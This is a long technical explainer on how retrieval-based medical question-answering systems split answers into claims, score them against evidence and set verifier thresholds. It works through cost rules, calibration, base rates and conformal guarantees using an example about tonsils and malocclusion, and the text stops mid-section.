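# Claim-by-claim verification in retrieval-based medical question answering, and what the verifier's threshold does to errors and coverage

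## How a medical answer is drafted from evidence and checked claim by claim

Medical question answering is the task of answering a health or clinical question in free text. Large language models do this fluently, but some of what they write is false, and some has no support in the medical literature. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either fault, and sometimes both. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches passages from a document collection and the language model writes its answer with those passages in its input, usually adding citations. But *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which only about half of generated sentences had a proper citation, and about three quarters of those citations supported the sentence.

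In claim-by-claim verification, a program splits the drafted answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. A separate model, the verifier, compares each claim with evidence and gives it a support score, usually between 0 and 1. The system keeps claims that score at or above a threshold and flags the rest. Raising the threshold removes more errors but also more correct content.

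Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which splits model-written biographies into atomic facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the idea to long answers on many subjects with SAFE, which takes its evidence from web search. FActScore and SAFE are used to grade models, whereas the medical systems described here use the same check to change or annotate an answer before anyone relies on it.

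### The example: tonsils, adenoids and a child's bite

A sample answer from BioGen can illustrate every step. BioGen is a shared task in which many teams run their systems on the same biomedical questions and experts judge a selection of the results. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) includes the answer as an example of what teams should produce. The question, "What are tonsils and adenoids, and how are they related to malocclusion?", comes from the parents of an eight-year-old girl with enlarged tonsils and adenoids and a Class II malocclusion. Malocclusion is a poor fit between the upper and lower teeth. In Class II the lower teeth sit too far back, and in Class III they sit too far forward.

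The task allows answers of up to 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence to abstracts in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The sample answer has seven sentences. The first three explain what tonsils and adenoids are and why infections enlarge them. The fourth links the enlargement to habitual mouth breathing and obstructive sleep apnea, and the fifth links mouth breathing to changes in how the jaws and face grow. The sixth cites two papers and says that most studies find more Class II or III malocclusion in children with enlarged tonsils and adenoids, with the class depending on where the enlarged tonsils are. The seventh cites one paper that found that tonsil size was not a risk factor. A verifier would have difficulty with both the disagreement between studies and the claim about what most studies find.

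### Retrieving and drafting

VerifAI, an open-source search engine for biomedical questions, retrieves evidence from an index of about 25.5 million PubMed abstracts before it drafts an answer. For each question it runs a keyword search and a search by meaning, rescales both sets of scores, adds them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and passes the ten best abstracts to a small language model. Košprdić and colleagues fine-tuned that model to put a PubMed number after each claim, using questions with cited answers from GPT-4 Turbo. On 908 test questions, the share of answers with no reference fell from 18.2% before fine-tuning to 0.6% after. The BioGen organisers' baseline also retrieves first. It fetches 1,000 abstracts, re-ranks them, keeps ten, and prompts a model to cite one to three of them in each sentence.

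Other systems draft from memory and retrieve only to check. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer cardiology questions in six or seven sentences without showing it any guideline text, and told it not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answer into claims. For each claim about what a guideline recommends, a search fetched five passages from a collection the team had built from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the claim with them. The team chose this order partly so they could study errors that occur naturally and that all come from the writing model rather than from a passage it misread.

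The order of searching and drafting also affects the check. In VerifAI, the verifier compares a claim only with the abstract it cites. If the search for the parents' question had returned the two papers that find a link and missed the one that does not, the draft would lack its seventh sentence, and the check would not reveal the omission. A fresh search for each claim might find the missing paper. But a model that drafts from memory can write a correct claim that the collection does not contain, leaving the check with no evidence to compare it with.

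### Splitting the answer into claims

FActScore's biographies were easy to split, because a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" is already close to a checkable fact. Medical answers are full of conditions, instructions and remarks to one particular patient. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, describe seven ways in which splitting goes wrong on such text:

- *Unverifiable.* "I spoke to your doctor" is a claim that no medical text can confirm.
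- *Hallucinated.* An answer began with the condition "If the tests are rare or uncommon", and the splitter turned this into the flat statement that the tests are rare.
- *Incomplete.* From the same sentence came a claim that the doctors may recommend a specialist, with the condition gone.
- *Wrongly structured.* "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is a command, and medical references rarely contain commands to compare it with.
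- *Context-dependent.* "Ice is good for this situation" means nothing once it stands alone.
- *Redundant.* The same claim appears twice and counts twice in any score.
- *Omitted.* The splitter passes over a checkable statement, so the verifier never receives it.

MedScore addresses these faults with a prompt that describes them to the splitting model, gives eight worked medical examples, and includes the surrounding text along with the sentence. The team tried it on 300 answers that doctors had written on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and that a language model had then expanded. FActScore's method produced 28.6 claims per answer and MedScore's 13.6. VeriScore, a method that tries to extract only verifiable claims, produced 3.9, and it returned no claims at all for 14.67% of the answers. When the researchers labelled claims by hand, 14 of FActScore's 75 were valid, against 28 of MedScore's 39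 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Those counts are weak evidence because they come from three answers, but it is still plausible that FActScore's method splits text too finely and that VeriScore avoids bad claims by skipping much of the content.

The harm from an omission depends on how the system builds its final text. An omitted statement disappears if the system reassembles the answer from the surviving claims, but it reaches the reader unchecked if the system edits the original draft.

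Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, argue that even well-made atomic claims are often too small for medicine, because a laboratory value needs its reference range and a diagnosis may rest on several findings together. They regrouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets", small groups of clauses that belong to one clinical judgement. They then measured how well verifiers found the false units, using F1, which is high only when a verifier catches most false units and rarely flags true ones. The strongest verifier, GPT-5.4, scored 0.321 on atomic claims and 0.431 on snippets that people had drawn up. It scored 0.429 on automatic snippets, but four of the other five verifiers did worse on these than on atomic claims. In a larger unit, a single false statement can be overlooked among true ones, so the annotation rules say to keep it separate.

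In the tonsil answer, the fourth sentence splits cleanly into a claim about mouth breathing and a claim about sleep apnea. The sixth needs more care because it contains a link between enlargement and malocclusion, a condition (where the enlarged tonsils are), and a statement about what most studies find. The statement about studies makes no sense on its own unless the splitter repeats the finding it refers to.

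### Matching a claim to evidence and scoring it

VerifAI treats the comparison as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a statement. Its verifier is a fairly small model, fine-tuned on pairs of scientific claims and abstracts, that labels each comparison as support, contradict or no evidence. Other systems give written instructions to a general language model. The instructions in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) are usefully strict. A passage counts only if it supports the whole claim, and the question supplies context but never evidence. For the parents' question, the verifier can use the girl's age to understand whom the answer is about, but not as evidence for a claim.

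Good evidence often doesn't match the claim directly. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a passage that states the dose per kilogram of body weight. Comparing the two requires assuming a weight and converting the dose. Similarly, the claim may be general but the evidence a trial in men aged 18 to 65, and the verifier must then decide whether the result applies more broadly. Studies also conflict, so the team added a fourth label, "ambiguous", to "supported", "refuted" and "no evidence". The sixth sentence of the tonsil answer would be a good candidate for this label if the verifier had all three papers.

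To apply a threshold, a system needs a number. An NLI model produces a probability for each label, and the probability of "support" can serve directly. A language model can write a score itself: *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) asks for one from 0 to 100 for how strongly the evidence justifies the complete claim. A cheaper method skips the verifier and measures similarity. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim $c$ in an answer to question $x$ as

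$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D}\,[\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(c,d)]_+$$

where $D$ is the set of retrieved documents, sim is the similarity between numerical representations of two texts, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. A claim scores well if some document resembles both the question and the claim. That is some way from entailment. "Tonsil size is a risk factor" and "tonsil size is not a risk factor" share nearly all their words, and a similarity score may barely separate them.

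The verifier in MedSNIP outputs a score between 0 and 1 that measures its confidence in its own verdict, rather than support for the claim. The verdict may be that the claim is false, so a claim that should be removed can have a score of 0.95. A threshold on this score determines whether the system accepts the verdict.

### What the reader sees at 0.5 and at 0.9

The table below paraphrases the fourth, sixth and seventh sentences of the tonsil answer. The fourth and sixth are split into claims, and the seventh is already a single claim. The last row is an error that is not in the published answer, added as an example of what the verifier should catch. All the scores are invented.

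| Claim | Invented support score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged tonsils and adenoids can lead to mouth breathing. | 0.96 | kept | kept |
| Enlarged tonsils and adenoids can cause obstructive sleep apnea. | 0.93 | kept | kept |
| Class II and III malocclusion are more common in children whose tonsils and adenoids are enlarged. | 0.81 | kept | flagged |
| The class of malocclusion depends on where the enlarged tonsils are. | 0.58 | kept | flagged |
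| Most studies find this link between enlargement and malocclusion. | 0.42 | flagged | flagged |
| One study found that tonsil size is not a risk factor for malocclusion. | 0.97 | kept | kept |
| Removing the tonsils always corrects malocclusion. (added error) | 0.70 | kept | flagged |

If the system deletes the claims it flags, then at a threshold of 0.5 the parents read that enlargement can cause mouth breathing and sleep apnea, that Class II and III malocclusion are more common in children like their daughter, and that one study found otherwise. They no longer learn what most studies found, and they still read the false claim that an operation always fixes the problem.

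A threshold of 0.9 removes both the false promise and the link. On malocclusion, it leaves only the study that found tonsil size not to be a risk factor. Every remaining sentence is well supported, yet the answer now suggests the opposite of what the original told the parents. The scores are made up, but the mechanism is realistic. A paper's abstract entails a sentence reporting its conclusion almost word for word, while a sentence about what most studies find needs several abstracts together, and perhaps a review that the search did not return. A strict threshold can therefore favour narrow statements over the synthesis the reader wanted.

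### What happens to a flagged claim

The simplest response is to delete any claim below the threshold, as *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does. A system could instead replace the claim with something the evidence supports, such as a sentence on what one of the two cited papers measured.

Masimov and colleagues' pipeline sends each refuted claim back to GPT-5.4 to be rewritten, then splits the new answer into claims and checks them, for up to three rounds. It stops early once no claim is labeled "refuted". A claim can lose that label because the rewrite corrected it, or merely because the rewrite made it vaguer. For example, "Enlarged tonsils may play a part in some children's malocclusion" would pass most verifiers, but the parents would learn very little from it.

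A low score may mean only that the right passage is missing, so another option is to search again. The verifier in MedSNIP writes a new query, adds the results to the evidence pool (all the passages gathered so far) and tries again, for at most five rounds. If it still lacks a confident verdict, a final prompt steers it towards abstaining. VerifAI leaves the text in place and colours supported sentences green, contradicted ones red, those without a reference grey and partly supported ones orange, leaving the reader to decide how to treat the orange ones.

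Systems also differ in which claims they flag. Masimov's pipeline acts only on refuted claims, so claims that the guidelines don't address go through. It also labels every claim about the individual patient "unverifiable", which keeps a patient's own details from counting as errors but leaves personal advice unchecked. Changing which verdicts count as flags has much the same effect as moving a threshold. Huang, Dai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to verify answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the errors. When only "refuted" counted as a flag, the check caught 25.6% of the errors. When "no evidence" and "ambiguous" counted too, it caught 55.8%, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 56.4% to 47.1%.

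### Supported by the evidence, or medically true

A support score measures how well the passages support a claim. The instructions in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* forbid the verifier from using outside medical knowledge and define its confidence as confidence in the assessment, "not confidence that the medical claim is true". Košprdić and colleagues likewise distinguish their NLI check from fact-checking in the broad sense.

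A claim can have a source's full support and still be wrong. Without the words that attribute the finding to one study, the seventh sentence of the tonsil answer would say that tonsil size is not a risk factor for malocclusion. One abstract fully supports that claim, but most of the literature disagrees with it, according to the same answer. Even good sources can contain mistakes, and Huang, Dai and colleagues found factual errors on a university hospital's website. Conversely, an unsupported claim may be true, or may have been true when the model's training data appeared. Masimov and colleagues manually reviewed 606 flagged claims and found 50 that were correct according to a source outside their four guidelines and that the guidelines did not directly contradict. Another 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

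A true-or-false label makes a claim's truth look more settled than it is. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) followed clinical experts as they checked medical claims from social media against trial evidence. Many claims were too vague to match to any trial, and the final verdicts were partly subjective. Whether a claim is correct can also depend on the patient. Iqbal and colleagues labelled each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the person in the question, and the labels differed for 124 of 2,524 snippets (4.9%). This small share includes advice that is sound in general but wrong for the patient who asked, an error that a verifier cannot catch by comparing the claim with a textbook.

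### Four quantities called recall

Papers on these systems use the word "recall" for at least four different things, and a strict threshold pushes them in different directions.

*Error recall* is the share of all bad claims that the verifier flags. The table has one bad claim, so error recall is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at 0.9. For real answers, nobody knows the full list of errors. Masimov and colleagues compute error recall over 59 errors that their clinical expert confirmed, but they looked for errors only among claims that at least one run of the pipeline had flagged. If every run missed some errors, those errors are not in the denominator and the true error recall is lower.

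*Claim retention* for good claims is the share of them that the verifier keeps. If the six claims from the published answer count as good, retention is 5/6 at the lower threshold and 3/6 at the higher one. The same table also gives flag precision and the residual error rate. Flag precision, the share of flagged claims that are bad, rises from 0/1 to 1/4. The residual error rate, the share of kept claims that are bad, falls from 1/6 to zero.

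*Completeness* is the share of necessary facts that an answer contains. Gupta and colleagues estimate it by pooling the sentences that the experts considered necessary from all teams' answers, sorting them by similarity into ten clusters, and counting how many clusters an answer has a sentence in. Checking claims one at a time cannot measure completeness, because a fact missing from the draft produces no claim to check. Deleting flagged claims can lower completeness but cannot raise it. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, the parents' answer loses the fact they asked about.

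*Document recall* is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. In BioGen, a document counts as relevant even if it contradicts the answer. The search determines recall before any claim is scored, so changing the threshold alone cannot improve it. Low recall can still cause a low support score. If the search missed the paper that backs a claim, a strict threshold will remove the claim even if it is true, and only another search could find the evidence needed to keep it.

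## What a threshold decides, and how error costs and base rates set it

A checked claim is either good or bad, and the system either keeps it or flags it. In the table, each letter stands for the number of claims with that outcome.

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims | $a$ (caught errors) | $b$ (missed errors) |
| Good claims | $c$ (false flags) | $d$ (good claims kept) |

In these letters, the four rates from the tonsil example are

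$$\text{error recall}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{flag precision}=\frac{a}{a+c},$$

$$\text{claim retention}=\frac{d}{c+d},\qquad \text{residual error rate}=\frac{b}{b+d}.$$

The false-flag rate is 1 minus claim retention. "Bad" can mean false or unsupported, as long as the meaning stays the same throughout. Error recall depends only on the bad claims and retention only on the good ones, so neither depends on how many errors the draft contained. Flag precision and the residual error rate depend on both groups, so they change when the share of bad claims in the drafts changes, even if the verifier stays the same.

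Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 flags claims in order of score, lowest first. Plotting flag precision against error recall at each step gives a precision-recall curve. Error recall never falls as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold never unflags a claim. Flag precision usually falls, because the obvious errors tend to have the lowest scores and a growing share of later flags are on correct claims. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports this decline for hallucination detectors in medical models.

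With few claims, the precision-recall curve moves in large jumps. In the invented scores for the tonsil answer, the two lowest belong to good claims, so precision starts at zero. A threshold of 0.75 also flags the false promise about surgery, which raises error recall to 1 and precision to 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.9 flags another good claim, the link between enlargement and malocclusion, so precision drops to 1/4 while recall stays at 1. A threshold of 0.75 is therefore better than 0.9 for this answer, but nobody could know that without the labels.

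### The cost rule

Suppose that keeping a bad claim costs $H$, deleting a good one costs $D$, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. For a claim that is good with probability $p$, keeping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)H$ and deleting it has an expected cost of $pD$. Keeping is at least as cheap when $(1-p)H \le pD$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{H}{H+D}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If keeping a bad claim is four times as bad as losing a good one, the threshold is 0.8, and if $H = 9D$, it is $9D/10D = 0.9$. So a team that picks 0.9 because it sounds strict enough has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that one kept error is as bad as nine lost good claims. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the general form of the rule to Charles Elkan.

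The same trade-off appears in proposals for grading language models. Under the scheme in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence level stated in the instructions. At $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses nine points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version in which answering has an expected score of $p - t$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining, on average, only when $p$ exceeds $t$. To apply this rule, the model still has to estimate $p$ accurately.

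The size of $D$ depends on what happens to a flagged claim. VerifAI colours doubtful text and leaves it in place, which presumably harms the reader less than deleting it. If a coloured warning on a good claim does a quarter as much harm as deletion, then $H = 9$ and $D = 0.25$ give a threshold of about 0.97. But some readers will believe a flagged error anyway, so flagging prevents less harm, which lowers the threshold.

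If $H$ is the harm from a false claim, $p$ should be the probability that the claim is true, and a support score is only a proxy for that probability.

### When the score is not a probability

The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are good. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that applying the cost threshold directly to a calibrated score is the best possible strategy for someone who sees only that score. A similarity score between two texts is not calibrated in this sense, and the confidence a language model states when asked can't be assumed to be calibrated without testing.

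*HalluScan* (2026) found a large gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. It sorted 600 model responses into eight equal groups by the detector's confidence that they were free of hallucination. In the most confident group, the average confidence was 0.93, yet 36% of the responses contained hallucinations. With $H = 9D$, the rule would keep a response scored 0.93. At the measured error rate, keeping it has an expected loss of $0.36 \times 9D = 3.24D$, about five times the $0.64D$ expected from deleting it. Part of the problem was that the detector's score barely reflected the subject, even though hallucination rates ranged from 2.5% on commonsense questions to 93% on scientific ones.

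One remedy is to recalibrate the scores against labelled claims. Another is to skip the formula, total the costs at each candidate threshold on labelled data, and choose the one with the lowest total. This needs only a score that ranks claims sensibly. With a single fixed threshold of 0.8, it hardly matters whether a claim's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to avoid estimating probabilities at all. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses that full calibration lets the operator calculate a new threshold when the costs or the share of errors change, without another round of labelling. Conformal filtering aims to guarantee a particular error rate on future answers, which neither remedy does.

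### What a deletion can cost in medicine

Deleting a claim can put a patient at risk, so $D$ should not be set close to zero. One test answer in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) is about empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, and an edited version leaves out the "sick day rules" for what to do with the drug during an illness. A patient who keeps taking it while vomiting risks euglycaemic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can occur with near-normal blood sugar. The recommendations left in the edited answer could all be correct and well supported, but its last line still calls the missing rules the part that prevents harm. A filter that deletes claims one at a time can also leave references to claims it has removed.

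A contraindication (a reason not to give someone a treatment) is the clearest case of a claim with a large $D$. On the harm-avoidance scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), recommending a directly contraindicated treatment gets the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, and omitting an essential safety caveat gets a 2.

Broader evidence suggests that missing content causes much of the harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built 100 cases from real requests by doctors for specialist advice, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems tested. The study also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which is the result of an extremely strict threshold. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared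 with 2.9% to 24.6% for the individual models. *IatroBench* (2026) also found that average harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while harm from what the models recommended stayed below 0.5 for four of them. An Opus model did that scoring, and Opus was one of the six.

These figures don't measure $D$ directly, because they count advice the models never wrote rather than advice a verifier removed. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an implied action as missing. Still, if advice matters when a model omits it, it probably also matters when a verifier removes it.

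### Better drafts make each flag less trustworthy

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, catching 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. If 20% of the claims are bad, it catches 180 bad claims and flags 80 good ones, so 180 of its 260 flags are right. If a better writing model brings the share of bad claims down to 2%, the same verifier catches 18 bad claims and flags 98 good ones, so 18 of its 116 flags are right.

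| Bad claims in the draft | Errors caught | False flags | Flag precision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 0.2% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the claims is bad, error recall is $r$ and the false-flag rate is $f$,

$$\text{flag precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The reader of the second set of answers is much better off, but a reviewer will find that five out of six flags are false alarms. Automatic deletion may also no longer be worthwhile. With $H = 5D$, catching 18 errors avoids a loss of $90D$, but deleting 98 good claims causes a loss of $98D$. With $H = 9D$, deletion is still worthwhile. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that the ROC curve, a common way of summarising detectors, hides this problem. The curve plots error recall against the false-flag rate, neither of which depends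 on how common errors are.

The threshold should therefore fall when the drafts improve, and if the scores are calibrated, Bayes' rule gives the amount. When 80% of claims were good, the odds that a claim was good were 4 to 1 before verification. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the verifier's evidence had multiplied the odds by 2.25. When 98% of claims are good, the starting odds are 49 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to about 110 to 1, a probability of 99%. To keep deleting only claims that are less than 90% likely to be good, the operator must lower the threshold on the old scores from 0.9 to about 0.42. This assumes that the verifier scores the remaining errors much as it scored the earlier ones. If a better writing model leaves mostly subtle errors, error recall also falls.

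Measurements from related tasks follow this arithmetic. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers on made-up and inaccurate citations. The verifiers checked the bibliographic details, not the claims. At a realistic rate of 2% bad entries, about 16% of the flags from the best independent verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were correct, and it caught 48% of the errors. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the errors but wrongly flagged 41% of the valid entries, which means that only about 4% of its flags would be correct at the same 2% rate. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised the share of errors it caught to 97% and the share of valid entries it wrongly flagged to 48%, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. A medical verifier could fail in the same way if it flags a claim whenever it finds no evidence.

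A verifier can still be precise at a low base rate if it raises few false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) covers 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. A fine-tuned open model flagged 272 reviews and caught all 20, for a precision of 7%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with a false-flag rate of 0.3%, or three or four false alarms, so more than four in five of its flags were right. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish 85% recall from 100% with much confidence, but the fine-tuned model clearly raised far more false alarms.

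### From correct claims to a correct answer

A low residual error rate per claim can still leave many answers with a mistake. If an answer has ten claims, each is 97% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $0.97^{10}$, or 74%. With 13.6 claims, the average number MedScore extracted per expanded forum answer, that chance falls to about 66%. For a ten-claim answer to be fully correct 95% of the time, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

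Errors are probably not independent, since one missing paper or one misread question can spoil several claims together. If all the errors fell in the same answers, 97% of answers would be fully correct, and if no two errors ever shared an answer, 70% would be. The average is 0.3 errors per answer in every case. Which figure matters depends on how the answer is used, because a clinician who acts on one dose needs that claim to be right, while a patient who follows the whole plan needs every claim to be right.

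### Abstention and risk-coverage curves

C. K. Chow studied declining to answer below a threshold in 1957, for pattern recognition, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how errors fall as a system refuses more inputs. In the simplest version, a wrong classification costs 1 and a refusal costs $c$ whatever the right answer was. The best policy is then to classify an input only if the chance of being right is at least $1-c$.

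Deleting a claim has a cost only if the claim was good, whereas Chow's refusal has a fixed cost. Refusal fits review by a clinician better, because the review takes time either way. Suppose $H = 9$, $D = 1$, and a review costs 0.5 and always finds the right answer. Then the policy with the lowest expected cost is to keep claims whose probability of being good is about 0.94 or more, delete those below 0.5, and send the rest to the clinician.

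*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, in its account of Chow's result, that refusing more has diminishing returns. When the threshold on a calibrated score reaches $t$, the next claim removed is bad with probability $1-t$. Half the claims removed at the margin are therefore bad at a threshold of 0.5, but only one in ten at 0.9, even though the average precision over all flags may be much higher. A team that looks only at average flag precision can underestimate how many good claims the last increase in the threshold removed.

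El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the modern version of the problem and described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies it to neural networks. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them, which for checked claims is the residual error rate. In the example with 200 bad claims, accepting every claim gives 100% coverage and 20% risk. The verifier's threshold lowers coverage to 74% and risk to 2.7%. A perfect verifier would reach zero risk at 80% coverage.

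*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three ways to choose a point on such a curve. A designer can assign penalties to errors and refusals, as the cost rule does. They can also cap the risk and keep as many cases as possible, or require a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. The cap is attractive in medicine because nobody has to choose a value for $D$, but the resulting threshold still implies one. Coverage also counts every claim equally, so losing the sick day rules lowers it no more than losing a definition of tonsils.

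### Thresholds that vary by claim

Since $H$ and $D$ differ between claims, the threshold can differ too. Wu and colleagues' scoring weights mild, moderate and severe harm 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of models. The weights are not based on patient outcomes, but they are good enough for an illustration. The assignments in this table are invented.

| Claim | Cost if bad and kept | Cost if good and deleted | Threshold |
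|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the tonsils always corrects malocclusion. | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Class II and III malocclusion are more common in children whose tonsils and adenoids are enlarged. | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Stop taking empagliflozin during a vomiting illness. | 1 | 24 | 0.04 |

The false promise about surgery, which scored 0.70, is now removed, and the link the parents asked about, which scored 0.81, is kept. Neither 0.5 nor 0.9 did both when applied to the whole answer. The last row is the weak point, because a threshold of 0.04 lets through almost any warning, including an invented one that could lead a patient to stop a drug they need. A medical fact filter in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) goes further and always retains red flags and negative constraints. That is reasonable there, because the filter removes irrelevant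 facts. In a filter for unsupported claims, the same exemption would leave the most consequential statements unchecked.

Varying the threshold can also compensate for errors in the score. Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of input rather than a single one. If a verifier scores statements about "most studies" too low because no single abstract entails them, it would be sensible to lower the threshold for those statements.

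Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, built a system for health research claims whose threshold depends on how bold the claim is. A language model first decides whether each retrieved paper supports, refutes or is neutral towards the claim. It then checks the paper against an 11-point list of methodological standards, such as handling of missing data and control of confounders. A paper's weight is the share of applicable checks it passes, reduced if its text repeats other evidence. With $H_S$, $H_R$ and $H_N$ as the total weights of supporting, refuting and neutral papers, the support score is

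$$HV=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{H_S+\lambda}{H_R+\lambda}-\alpha\log(1+H_N)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are constants tuned on data. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, one supporting paper with a weight of 0.8 and no opposition would give a score of 0.9. An equally sound refuting paper would bring it down to 0.5. A poor paper with a weight of 0.3 would still score 0.8 if nothing opposed it, so under that setting the absence of disagreement counts for more than quality.

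The threshold is an average of two numbers. The first is a preset value for the standard of evidence the claim requires, which a language model rates from "plausible evidence" to "settled science". The second is a boldness score from a regression on the claim's specificity, its testability and that same standard. The system raises the threshold when more papers are available and keeps it between 0.5 and 0.95. The team calibrated this method on human ratings of 60 claims, paired with hypothetical studies that a language model had written with deliberate flaws.

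Unlike the cost rule, VERIRAG's threshold does not reflect what an error or an omission would do to a patient. It rises with the boldness of the claim. Boldness is a reason to think a claim less likely to be true, so a calibrated score would already give a bold claim a lower $p$, and the threshold would not need to rise as well. The adjustment is understandable because VERIRAG's score has no term for how plausible the claim was beforehand. Under the cost rule, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 would mean that keeping a false claim is between one and 19 times as bad as dropping a true one. VERIRAG therefore cannot treat dropping a true claim as the worse error, which the sick day rules would require.

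Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 claims drawn from retracted papers, each with four sets of evidence: the retracted papers alone, those plus refuting papers, a broader collection, and the later literature without the retracted work. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims, rose from 0.53 on the first set to 0.65 on the last. The best competing method on each set scored between 0.40 and 0.53. There were about 20 invalid claims for every valid one, so calling every claim invalid would score about 0.49, which makes these results less impressive. Most of the competitors scored below that. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where calling every claim invalid scores zero, VERIRAG got 0.25 to 0.40 and no competitor exceeded 0.18, so it does seem to have some ability to tell valid claims from invalid ones. With only about five valid claims, changing a couple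 of verdicts would noticeably shift either measure.

The team also removed the dynamic threshold, and macro F1 on the third evidence set fell from 0.59 to 0.22, but they don't say what replaced it. For the score to fall that far below 0.49, the altered system must have accepted many invalid claims, which a stricter fixed threshold might have prevented. The experiment shows that VERIRAG needs a suitable threshold, but a fair test of varying the threshold by claim would compare the dynamic threshold with the best single threshold chosen on the same calibration data.

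## Thresholds calibrated to a statistical guarantee

Unlike the cost rule, conformal filtering doesn't need a weight for each kind of error or a score that works as a probability. The operator chooses an error rate, labels the claims in a set of past answers as good or bad, and calculates the threshold from those labels. On similar questions, the share of filtered answers that contain a bad claim will then be, on average, no higher than the chosen rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching error rates to the output of any model.

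The error rate applies to whole answers. At a 95% target, 95 of every 100 filtered answers should have no bad claims. Since most answers have several claims, each claim has to be right more than 95% of the time. The resulting thresholds are therefore often much stricter than "95%" suggests.

### From labelled answers to a threshold

The team runs its system on $n$ past questions, splits the answers into claims, and has the verifier score every claim. Then people, or another model, label each claim as good or bad. For each answer $i$, the team records $V_i$, the highest support score among its bad claims. A threshold just above $V_i$ would have removed every bad claim from that answer. If the answer had no bad claims, it needed no filtering, so $V_i$ is $-\infty$. The only bad claim in the tonsil answer, the promise about surgery, scored 0.70, so $V_i$ for that answer would be 0.70.

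Next the team sorts the values from lowest to highest, $V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(n)}$, and picks one by its rank. If $\alpha$ is the error rate the operator will tolerate, the rank and the threshold $\tau$ are

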